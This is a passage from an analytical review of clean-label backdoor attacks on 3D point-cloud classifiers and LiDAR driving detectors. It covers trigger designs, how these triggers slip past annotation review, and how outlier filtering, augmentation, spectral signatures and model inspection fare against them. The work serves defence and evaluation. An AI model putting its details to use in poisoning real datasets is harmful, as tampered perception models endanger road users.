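*Information Blackhole*, from September 2026, attacks autoencoders instead of classifiers. An autoencoder has no class labels, because the correct output is the input itself. The attacker trains it to turn triggered shapes into a chosen shape, which acts as a false label. Even with these false targets, an autoencoder under a simple attack often rebuilds the original object, because the object's geometry interferes with the trigger. PointCBA has the same problem with tables, but in that attack the original shape also matches the label.

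The closest clean-label successor to PointCBA is the more restricted PointCBA-S, from 2025. Shan and colleagues don't report its success rate. The other two recent clean-label attacks, BadMDA and MIRAGE, target LiDAR detectors.

Shan and colleagues report PointCBA's success rate as 45% to 66% and call the attack impractical. Their range omits PointCBA's best result, 82.5%. Four years after Li and colleagues published PointCBA, its success rates were still the usual reference point for what an attacker can achieve without changing labels.

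## Why does annotation review miss the poisoned samples, and what can a reviewer still see?

A clean-label attacker gives up some attack success in exchange for poisoned samples that pass a label check. Li and colleagues designed PointCBA for a victim who inspects or redoes the labels before training.

Correcting labels can make a mislabelled poisoned sample harmless, but it doesn't help against clean-label poison. Suppose a chair with a sphere beside it is labelled "table", and a reviewer changes the label to "chair". The sphere now adds little to the model's ability to predict the label, because the chair's own shape is enough. The correction works even if the reviewer never notices the sphere. But a reviewer who relabels one of PointCBA's rotated tables writes "table" again, so the poison stays in the training set.

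### What reviewers check in 3D datasets

Annotation review compares a sample with its label. For a classifier's training set, the reviewer only has to decide whether the shape belongs to the recorded class. A street scan takes more work. In *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), expert annotators gave a class, attributes such as a pedestrian's pose, and a 3D box to every object that reflected at least one laser or radar point. The annotations went through several validation steps. The dataset has 1.4 million boxes in 40,000 annotated frames, about 35 per frame.

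Annotators also work from written guidelines. According to *AutoExpert* (2025), the guidelines for driving datasets define each class with a description and a few pictures, and domain experts typically oversee the work.

Some checks read only the annotation files, not the scans. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (Freund, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which the German railway company Deutsche Bahn developed for its training data. It applies fixed rules, such as flagging any person more than 3 metres tall. A rule about size could catch a dirty-label attack on a detector, because a pedestrian relabelled as a car would appear in the file as a car 0.6 metres wide. No such rule can catch a clean-label attack, which leaves the annotation file unchanged.

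Manual review of every annotation is slow, so reviewers may check only a sample, which Freund and colleagues warn can badly misjudge a dataset's quality. Sampling doesn't protect the attacker much, though. If a reviewer opened a random 5% of the 3,260 training frames in MIRAGE, the chance of opening at least one of the 16 poisoned frames would be

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%.$$

A poisoned frame will therefore often appear on a reviewer's screen. The attack relies on the reviewer looking at it and approving the label.

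### What error-finding tools look for

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) sorts the label errors in detection datasets, including KITTI, into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. A car with a correct box and a ball of extra points has none of these errors.

One way to find annotation errors in LiDAR data is to check where a trained detector confidently disagrees with the annotation. In *LMD*, Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to predict how well each detected box should overlap a true one, using 90 features such as the detector's confidence, the box's dimensions and the number of points inside. They ranked the detections that matched no annotation by predicted overlap and reviewed the top 100 by hand. On nuScenes, 43 of these pointed to real annotation errors, compared with 6 when ranking by the detector's own confidence and 3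 when choosing unmatched detections at random.

A pedestrian relabelled as a car could rank high on such a list, because a good detector would still report a pedestrian there. With one of MIRAGE's poisoned cars, the detector reports a car where the annotation marks one, so there is no disagreement to list.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) corrects boxes by finding positions that fit the points tightly and follow a physically possible path. A spinning scanner takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, in which a car at motorway speed moves 3 metres, so annotators can easily draw a box where the car was slightly earlier or later. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. A ball that stuck out of a car's box would worsen the fit, but the method treats the points as correct and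 would move the box.

Ordinary mistakes also survive review. Deutsche Bahn's tool found errors in 2.18% of 1.65 million annotation elements from a dataset that people had already checked. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) notes that when an object returns few points, annotators have to guess how far it extends. Reviewers of such data are used to objects that look incomplete or odd.

### Ranking samples by their loss

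Another signal is the training loss, which is high when a model gives the recorded label a low probability. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) uses it to flag possible label errors in image datasets, and the researchers checked 200 flagged cases per dataset by hand.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested a simple way to choose which training images to inspect for backdoors. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which had a trigger and a false label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would have included fewer than one on average.

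The other 80 stayed hidden. Deleting only the 20 might not have stopped the attack, since about 75 mislabelled images were enough for a very successful one. But a reviewer who saw the same corner pattern on 20 plainly mislabelled images would know to search for that pattern in the other images.

A correctly labelled sample can still appear on a list of high-loss samples. If the classifier gives the recorded label of an easy sample a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If an attacker makes a correctly labelled sample hard enough to lower the probability to 0.20, the loss is 1.6, about thirty times that of the easy sample. A blatantly mislabelled sample with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9.

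Whether this happens depends on how the attack works. The table gives the predicted loss from a model trained on trusted data. These predictions are based on each attack's design, and nobody has measured the actual losses in the work described here.

| Poisoned sample | What the attacker's changes do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chair relabelled "table" (dirty-label) | leave the shape a recognisable chair | very high |
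| Table from PointCBA | move its features away from other tables | raised |
| Chair from PointNCBW | move its features close to the target class | high |
| Chair from MorphNet | make it more typical of a chair to a clean model | low |
| Car from MIRAGE | add points that suggest a car to the surrogate | low |

The classifier has to learn from trusted data, because a model trained on the poisoned set can use the trigger to get the label right.

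When a tilted table does reach the top of the list, the reviewer sees a table labelled "table" and naturally concludes that the ranking raised a false alarm, which reviewers often expect. In the nuScenes test, 57 of the 100 best proposals didn't count as errors, partly because Riedlinger and colleagues didn't count unclear cases. A loss ranking can bring clean-label poison to a reviewer's attention, but it only helps if the reviewer also asks why a correctly labelled table was so hard to classify.

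### What the 0% mismatch score measures

Wei and colleagues use the mismatch between labels and true categories as their measure of stealth. If *D<sub>m</sub>* is the set of altered samples, *y* the original category and *y*′ the label in the published dataset, the score is

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{1}{|D_m|}\sum_{D_m} \mathbb{1}[\,y' \neq y\,].$$

This formula doesn't use the point cloud. A dirty-label attacker who takes samples from other classes scores 100% by construction, and an attacker who never edits a label scores 0%. PointNCBW would still score 0% if it replaced every chair with a random scatter of points, so the score doesn't measure what a person would notice.

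Wei and colleagues concede that extremely detailed human inspection might reveal their watermark, but they consider such inspection nearly impossible for large datasets because of the cost. The cost depends on the dataset. At five seconds per shape, one person could look at all 9,843 training shapes in ModelNet40 in about 14 hours. At that speed, the 1.4 million boxes in nuScenes would take about 1,900 hours, or a year of full-time work. That would be expensive but possible for a company, and annotators already look at each object when they draw its box.

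The papers on PointCBA, PointNCBW and MIRAGE don't report any test in which people tried to find the poisoned point clouds. Their evidence for stealth consists of example pictures, limits on the perturbation and distances between shapes. In a proper test, reviewers would see a mix of poisoned and clean samples and judge separately whether the label was right and whether someone had tampered with the object. The two questions need separate answers because a reviewer could accept a poisoned sample's label and still notice the tampering.

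The test would also have to count false alarms. Suppose reviewers recognised 80% of the 98 altered shapes in a watermarked ModelNet40, but also suspected 5% of the 9,745 normal ones. They would flag about 78 altered shapes and 487 normal ones, so the owner could reasonably call the watermark stealthy.

### How visible is a rotation?

A rotation of 25°, the most PointCBA allows, moves a point 0.5 from the axis by about 0.22. The shapes are scaled to fit a cube with sides of length 1, so the point moves more than a fifth of the cube's width. Rotating a tabletop as wide as the cube about a horizontal axis leaves one edge 0.42 higher than the other. A table rotated about a vertical axis stays level, and if it is round, it looks the same as before.

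Li and colleagues call the rotation limit modest and chose it to keep the change unnoticeable. They also point out that 3D datasets are usually either aligned or supplied with orientation labels. In an aligned set, a reviewer who displayed all the tables side by side would probably notice the tilted ones at once, because PointCBA alters half of the class. In a set with varied poses, a 25° tilt would not stand out, but it would also help the attack less.

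Keeping the label correct can therefore force the attacker to change the shape more. The dirty-label attack that uses rotation as its trigger needs a turn of only about 5°, which moves the same point by 0.04. The rotation in PointCBA moves that point five times as far, and the attack also needs a sphere.

PointNCBW does not limit how far a shape can be rotated. Its search tries 30 random rotations and refines the best one. With the published step sizes, the refinement can change each angle by only about 16°, so the random start largely determines the result. Well under 1% of random rotations turn the shape by 25° or less in total, and a batch of 30 usually contains none. Most of the altered shapes should end up far from their original pose, with some of the chairs on their sides or upside down.

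Wei and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their description of the resulting rotations as "inherently subtle". Their example for comparing perturbation strengths is a bottle, whose symmetry hides any turn about its long axis. Their distance measure compares the rotated shape before and after its individual points are moved, so it doesn't measure the rotation. This Chamfer distance was 0.004 whether the search used 0, 15 or 30 starting rotations.

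An upside-down chair is still obviously a chair, so a reviewer who checks only the labels will accept it. If the dataset is aligned, the reviewer would notice the chair in almost any check of the shapes.

### Clusters, bent parts and photographs

PointCBA's sphere is 0.1 wide and is near a corner of the cube. PointNCBW's is half as wide, with 50 points packed into a space where an ordinary surface would have only a few. In a viewer that displayed the cube 500 pixels wide, the spheres would be about 50 and 25 pixels across. A person looking for additions could find either one, although PointNCBW's sphere is closer to the middle of the cube and may be hidden among the parts of some objects. PointCBA's sphere never moves, so a reviewer who overlaid all the tables would see it grow denser with each poisoned table.

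Li and colleagues argue that a trigger can pass for noise because real scans contain stray points and partly hidden objects. That is plausible for real scans, but their experiments use shapes sampled from CAD models. These shapes have no stray points, so a reviewer who sees a small ball floating beside a table has no reason to dismiss it as noise.

MorphNet adds no separate object, so a reviewer would have to notice a bent lamp or an uneven surface. Bent parts are harder to judge than an extra ball, since lamps come in many shapes and the reviewer has no original to compare against.

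MIRAGE's digital trigger should be the easiest to see up close. The insertion rule appears to centre the ball on the car and rest it on the ground. If the points roughly kept their starting arrangement, a 2-metre ball would stick out half a metre above the roof of a 1.5-metre-tall car. It would also fill the inside of the car with points, whereas a real scan mostly records the outer surfaces. The number of points could also reveal the trigger. In nuScenes, objects 80 metres away contain at most about 100 laser points, but MIRAGE adds 1,000 at any distance. KITTI's scanner is denser, but a distant car with 1,000 extra points would still look strange.

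Driving datasets also include camera images, which Riedlinger and colleagues used to decide whether an annotation was wrong. A photograph of a digitally poisoned scene would show an ordinary car without the ball that appears in the point cloud. The label would be correct for both, despite this mismatch. A physical trigger would remove the mismatch by appearing in the photograph too, but a reviewer could then see it there. Parsons and Li suggest that people might take their proposed object for street furniture or an art installation, and rate its visual stealth as "moderate rather than high".

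### Is it realistic to edit labels?

Parsons and Li argue that dirty-label attacks on driving data require access to the labels, which attackers don't have, but that anyone can put an object on a public street.

The argument is convincing for a company that records and labels everything itself. It is weaker for public datasets, because scans and annotations are usually distributed together, so someone who tampers with a download can edit both. The threat model in *MIRAGE* allows for this, since the attacker can insert poisoned samples by compromising data collection or a third party's distribution of the dataset. The paper's conclusion describes a weaker attacker, who cannot submit samples and can only place an object in the street. The experiments match the stronger attacker, because Parsons and Li added the points to the files.

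Annotation review can also miss incorrect labels. People had already checked nuScenes and the railway dataset, and both still contained many errors. Sixteen false labels would hardly change the error rate of a dataset with thousands of boxes, and a reviewer who found one might correct it as an ordinary mistake. Correct labels make the poison harder to catch in review, but an attacker with access to the files could still succeed with false ones.

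An attacker may need only a short recording from the street to get enough poisoned frames. nuScenes has annotations for two frames per second, so 16 frames would take 8 seconds of recording. Poisoning 0.5% of the dataset would take 200 frames, or 100 seconds. But the attacker can't choose which recordings the company keeps. The nuScenes team drove for 15 hours and manually selected about five and a half hours of interesting scenes, which may or may not have included a parked car with a strange object on it.

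A street attacker also can't be sure how annotators will label the object. In the MIRAGE experiments, Parsons and Li added the ball after the boxes were drawn, so it could not affect them. Annotators of a real scene would see the car and the object together. Annotators typically fit a box to the points at an object's edges, as Justo Miro and colleagues explain, so they might draw a larger box that includes the trigger or give the trigger its own box. These labels would still be honest, but they would differ from those in the experiments, and the attack might work less well with them.

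## Which other checks catch or weaken the poison?

Some checks don't use labels. They clean the points, vary the training shapes, search the model's internal features or inspect the finished model. Such a check may find the poisoned samples so that the victim can delete them, or it may stop the trigger from working while the samples stay undetected in the training set.

Most tests on clean-label point-cloud attacks measure only whether the trigger still works. The table gives results reported for MorphNet by Tian and colleagues, for PointCBA by Li and colleagues, and for PointNCBW by Wei and colleagues. The PointNCBW figures are watermark success rates, and a dash marks a test not reported in the attack's paper.

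| Check | What the test measures | MorphNet | PointCBA | PointNCBW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | success without a check | 82.4% (MorphNet\*: 62.8%) | baseline | 82.1% |
| Outlier removal | whether the trigger works | 5.6% (MorphNet\*: 17.7%) | almost no loss; about 8 points with 20 neighbours | 82.0% |
| Random rotation in training | whether the trigger works | 58.1% | loss under 10 points | 78.2% |
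| Jitter, noise or scaling in training | whether the trigger works | 73.3% | loss of at most 5 points | 79.4% |
| Spectral signatures | whether the filter finds the samples | 38% poison among suspects, against 30% by chance | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | whether the model looks backdoored | not detected | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean shapes | whether the trigger works | – | – | 81.5% |
| Removal designed against the attack | whether the trigger works | – | – | 75.6% |

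Li and colleagues don't say whether PointCBA's percentage losses are in percentage points or relative to the starting value. For an attack that starts at 53.8%, an 8% loss would leave about 46% in the first case and 49% in the second.

No new tests of these three attacks seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### Outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point, the filter computes *d<sub>i</sub>*, the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours. If μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud, the filter deletes every point with

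$$d_i > \mu + \alpha s.$$

The victim chooses *k* and the threshold α.

MorphNet moves each point separately and leaves some of them isolated. When Tian and colleagues filtered the morphed test shapes before the model classified them, mean attack success fell from 82.4% to 5.6% on ModelNet40 and from 76.7% to 4.8% on ShapeNetCore. The filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Even a trigger with no effect would score 2.5% on ModelNet40, because the model's answer for each shape would match the target for exactly one of the 40 classes.

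MorphNet\*, the version with a penalty on stray points, kept 17.7% on ModelNet40 and 15.1% on ShapeNetCore. The penalty adds about 12 points if the victim filters and subtracts about 20 if the victim doesn't. On these figures, it benefits the attacker only if the chance of filtering is above about 62%.

The same filter had almost no effect on the sphere in PointCBA when Li and colleagues used settings from DUP-Net, a 2019 defence against adversarial point clouds. The loss reached about 8 points only when they raised *k* to 20. Tian and colleagues also took their settings from DUP-Net, so the triggers probably explain most of the difference between the two papers' results.

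A compact sphere survives because the filter deletes points that are too far from their neighbours, and the sphere's points are closer together than those on the rest of the object. PointNCBW's sphere has 50 points and is 0.05 wide, so a point's 20 nearest neighbours are all within 0.05, at an average distance of about 0.02 if the points are spread evenly over the sphere. For an ordinary point on an object with a surface area of 1, sampled with 1,024 points, the average is about 0.05. Wei and colleagues instead suggest that the sphere survives because it is about as dense as the rest of the shape or less dense, but a lower density would make it easier to remove.

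Filtering the watermarked training set with *k* = 20 neighbours changed the watermark success rate from 82.1% to 82.0%. In the example shown, no threshold from 0.5 to 2 standard deviations removed the sphere. A larger *k* might work better, because with *k* above 49 the neighbours of every sphere point would have to include points from the object, which could be much further away. But this sphere lies near the middle of the cube, where parts of the object may be close to it.

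General statements about this filter can mislead. The two clean-label attacks that insert a compact sphere lost little or no effectiveness under it, although Shan and colleagues call it particularly effective against triggers made of inserted points, and Feng and colleagues describe inserted clusters as sensitive to it. Those descriptions should hold for scattered points.

The filter also doesn't find poisoned samples, since it deletes points from every shape and doesn't flag any as suspicious. A victim could count the deletions and inspect the shapes that lost the most points, but this would miss a sphere that the filter leaves in place. A better check for the sphere, which Wei and colleagues didn't try, would look for points that are too close together. It would raise some false alarms, because thin objects such as lamp stands can be dense too.

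It also matters when the victim filters. Tian and colleagues' result shows that filtering test shapes disables the trigger, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on filtered data would still learn the trigger. Filtering only the training set would test this, and would partly make up for the missing clean-model control. If the filter removed most of the poison, much of the attack's remaining success on unfiltered test shapes would be an ordinary adversarial effect rather than the backdoor.

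### Rotating and jittering the training shapes

Data augmentation doesn't identify any poison, but randomly changing the training shapes may keep the model from learning the trigger.

Tian and colleagues rotated each training shape at random to one of the 24 orientations that quarter turns can produce, which lowered MorphNet's attack success rate from 82.4% to 58.1%. Random scaling and jitter, which moves each point slightly, lowered it to 73.3%, and all three together lowered it to 53.9%. They conclude that augmentation is not a good defence, since more than half of the attacks still succeed. Some of the drop may have little to do with the backdoor, since a PointNet trained on rotated shapes may also be harder to fool with ordinary adversarial examples.

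Rotation reduced PointCBA's success rate by less than 10 percentage points. This is surprising because the victim rotates the sphere together with the object, which changes the sphere's position each time, and success had dropped to 19.9% when Li and colleagues varied that position directly. Rotation may do less harm to the attack because it keeps the sphere at the same distance from the centre and in the same place relative to the object, whereas a free shift changes both.

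Wei and colleagues tested PointNCBW with rotations of up to 180° in either direction about all three axes. The watermark still succeeded 78.2% of the time, and adding random noise to the points left it at 79.4%. One would expect rotation to weaken it more, because the watermark works only if a rotated chair looks like a keyboard to the network, and a network trained on chairs in every orientation should recognise it as a chair.

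The augmentation seems to have been mild, because the model's accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 88.2%. Zhao and colleagues, by comparison, measured a mean accuracy of 69.5% after rotating every training shape about all three axes. Wei and colleagues may have mixed rotated shapes with upright ones. If so, a victim who rotated every shape might weaken the watermark much more, but would probably also lose accuracy.

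### Spectral signatures

A filter based on spectral signatures tries to find the poisoned samples themselves. Brandon Tran and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It relies on a trigger leaving a common trace in the model's feature space, and it handles one class at a time:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the feature vector of every sample in the class.
2. Subtract the class's average vector, then find the direction *v* along which the remaining vectors vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has these vectors as its rows.
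3. Score each sample by how far its vector extends along *v*.
4. Delete the samples with the highest scores and train again.

A fixed trigger should be easy to find in this way. Suppose a share ε of the class contains the trigger, and the trigger moves every sample's features by the same vector Δ. If the trigger is unrelated to the samples' other features, the variance along the direction of Δ rises by

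$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

If the variance added by the shift Δ exceeds the class's ordinary variation, *v* points along Δ and the poisoned samples stand out. When the trigger differs from sample to sample, the shifts point in different directions and partly cancel, so no single direction gains as much variance.

Tian and colleagues tested a version of the filter on MorphNet with 30% of each class poisoned. They scored samples by the cosine similarity between their features and *v*, and treated the top half as suspect. On average, 38.03% of that half was poisoned, compared with the 30% expected from a random half. The share ranged from 28.9% to 46.1% across classes.

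They contrast this 38% with about 93.3% in an earlier test on video models, but that comparison is unfair. If 30% of a class is poisoned, at most 60% of the suspect half can be poisoned, even with a perfect filter. At 38%, the suspect half contained 63% of the poisoned samples, compared with 50% by chance. Deleting that half would also discard 44% of the clean samples, and 22% of the remaining samples would still be poisoned.

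Tian and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to a trigger that adapts to each sample. The filter may also have failed because the generator barely changes the poisoned training samples, which already belong to the target class. Measuring how far the generator moves these samples' features would help distinguish the two explanations.

Li and colleagues report no such test for PointCBA, although its sphere is the same in every poisoned sample and should leave a clearer trace. However, the scores would not separate the poisoned and clean groups, because PointCBA poisons half of the class. The poisoned group lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the class average and the clean group lies ε‖Δ‖ from it, so the distances are equal when ε = 1/2. A plot of the positions along *v* might still show two clusters, and looking at a few shapes from each would reveal which one contains spheres.

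Wei and colleagues don't report a spectral test for PointNCBW either. Their watermark alters only about 1% of the samples in the other classes, so by the formula it adds much less variance to each class, unless it shifts the features very far.

### Inspecting and repairing the trained model

Neural Cleanse (2019) inspects the model instead of the data. For each class, it searches for the smallest single change that makes the model assign inputs from other classes to that class. A backdoor should make this change unusually small for the target class. The method compares the size of each class's change with the median to compute an anomaly index, and treats values above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

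MorphNet's usual attack gives every class a backdoor, so no class should stand out. Tian and colleagues therefore tested a model with only one target class, and the model's anomaly index stayed below 2. They suggest that no single change can reproduce a trigger that differs for every shape. The method would probably miss PointNCBW too, because it searches for changes that make the model predict a class, while PointNCBW's sphere keeps the model from predicting the target class.

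Even a correct alarm wouldn't identify the poisoned samples. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *CloudFort* to a similar point-cloud method that reconstructs the trigger from the model. The victim still has to find those samples and retrain the model.

Fine-tuning is meant to remove the backdoor without finding the poison. Wei and colleagues trained a PointNet on the watermarked data for 200 epochs, then for another 200 on a random 20% of the unaltered samples. The watermark success rate fell only from 82.1% to 81.5%, probably because clean shapes contain no sphere. Under the last layer's update rule, training on them would then hardly change the weights from the sphere's feature. It can still disturb the backdoor by changing earlier layers, but that seems to have had very little effect here.

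Wei and colleagues also designed a removal method for a user who knows how PointNCBW works, but not which class, trigger or samples the owner chose. Every ten epochs, the user rotates each training shape to move its features as far as possible from their current position, which should undo the resemblance between the altered chairs and the keyboards. The watermark success rate fell to 75.6%, the lowest in any of their removal tests, with an accuracy of 88.5%. That success rate is only 2.6 points below the result with random rotation, and still far above the roughly 39% that the ownership test requires with 100 keyboards.

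The method targets the rotated shapes but not the spheres. A user who knows how the watermark works also knows that about 1% of the shapes contain the same small cluster in the same place. The user could find the altered samples by searching for repeated clusters and delete them before training, so the 75.6% doesn't show how well the watermark would survive the best attempt to remove it.

### Checks when the model is in use

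Two defences leave the training data alone and deal with the trigger at test time. *PointCRT* (2023) describes a detector that applies several types of corruption to each input and records how severe each must be to change the model's answer. A second classifier then flags inputs with an unusual pattern of resistance. The average AUC, the chance that a triggered input looks more suspicious than a clean one, was above 0.934. That average doesn't show how well the detector handles clean-label attacks, which could be harder to detect if a weaker backdoor makes the model's answer less resistant to corruption. Lan and colleagues add that the detector needs clean samples for reference.

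CloudFort divides the space around an object into eight regions and makes eight copies of the cloud, each with one region missing. It repeats this with the dividing planes rotated by 45° about each axis, which gives 32 copies in total. The poisoned model then classifies every copy. If the trigger lies in one region, the model should assign the copy without that region to the object's true class and the other seven to the target class. CloudFort uses this pattern to recover the true class.

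Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort only on the dirty-label attack of Xiang and colleagues. For seven of eight class pairs, CloudFort reduced the attack's success rate to 14% or less on all three networks. When the attack aimed to make the networks classify cars as plants, its success rate was still 94% on PointNet, 76% on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the similar features of the two classes.

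PointCBA's sphere is a compact cluster at test time, so CloudFort might also work on it. MorphNet's changes are spread over the whole shape, so most of them would remain in every copy. Neither defence would find the poisoned samples in the training set.

### LiDAR detectors

Parsons and Li argue that standard defences would have trouble with MIRAGE, but do not test this. They reason that feature-space filters need one vector per sample, while a street scan contains many objects and the trigger is only a small part of the scene. PointCRT and CloudFort have a similar limitation because they are designed for one label per input, whereas a detector returns a varying number of boxes. Outlier removal could also delete the few points that a distant pedestrian returns, making the detector worse at finding such pedestrians.

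The last argument fits how the filter works. MIRAGE inserts four copies of each trigger point only millimetres apart, so if the filter used three neighbours or fewer, each copy's nearest neighbours would all be other copies of the same point. A distant pedestrian's points are much further apart, so the filter would delete them first.

MorphNet got past spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse, but outlier removal stopped most of its attacks, even in the version designed to resist the filter. Parsons and Li also cite MorphNet as evidence that clean-label attacks on point clouds already defeat the standard defences tested against them, but these results only partly support that claim.

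As a simple first test on MIRAGE, Parsons and Li could apply outlier removal or random point deletion to the 200 triggered test scans and count how many pedestrians and cyclists the detector still labels as cars. They would also have to run the same filter on ordinary scans to measure how many real pedestrians it makes the detector miss. Separately, they could check whether the 16 poisoned training frames have an unusual number of points on a car for its distance.
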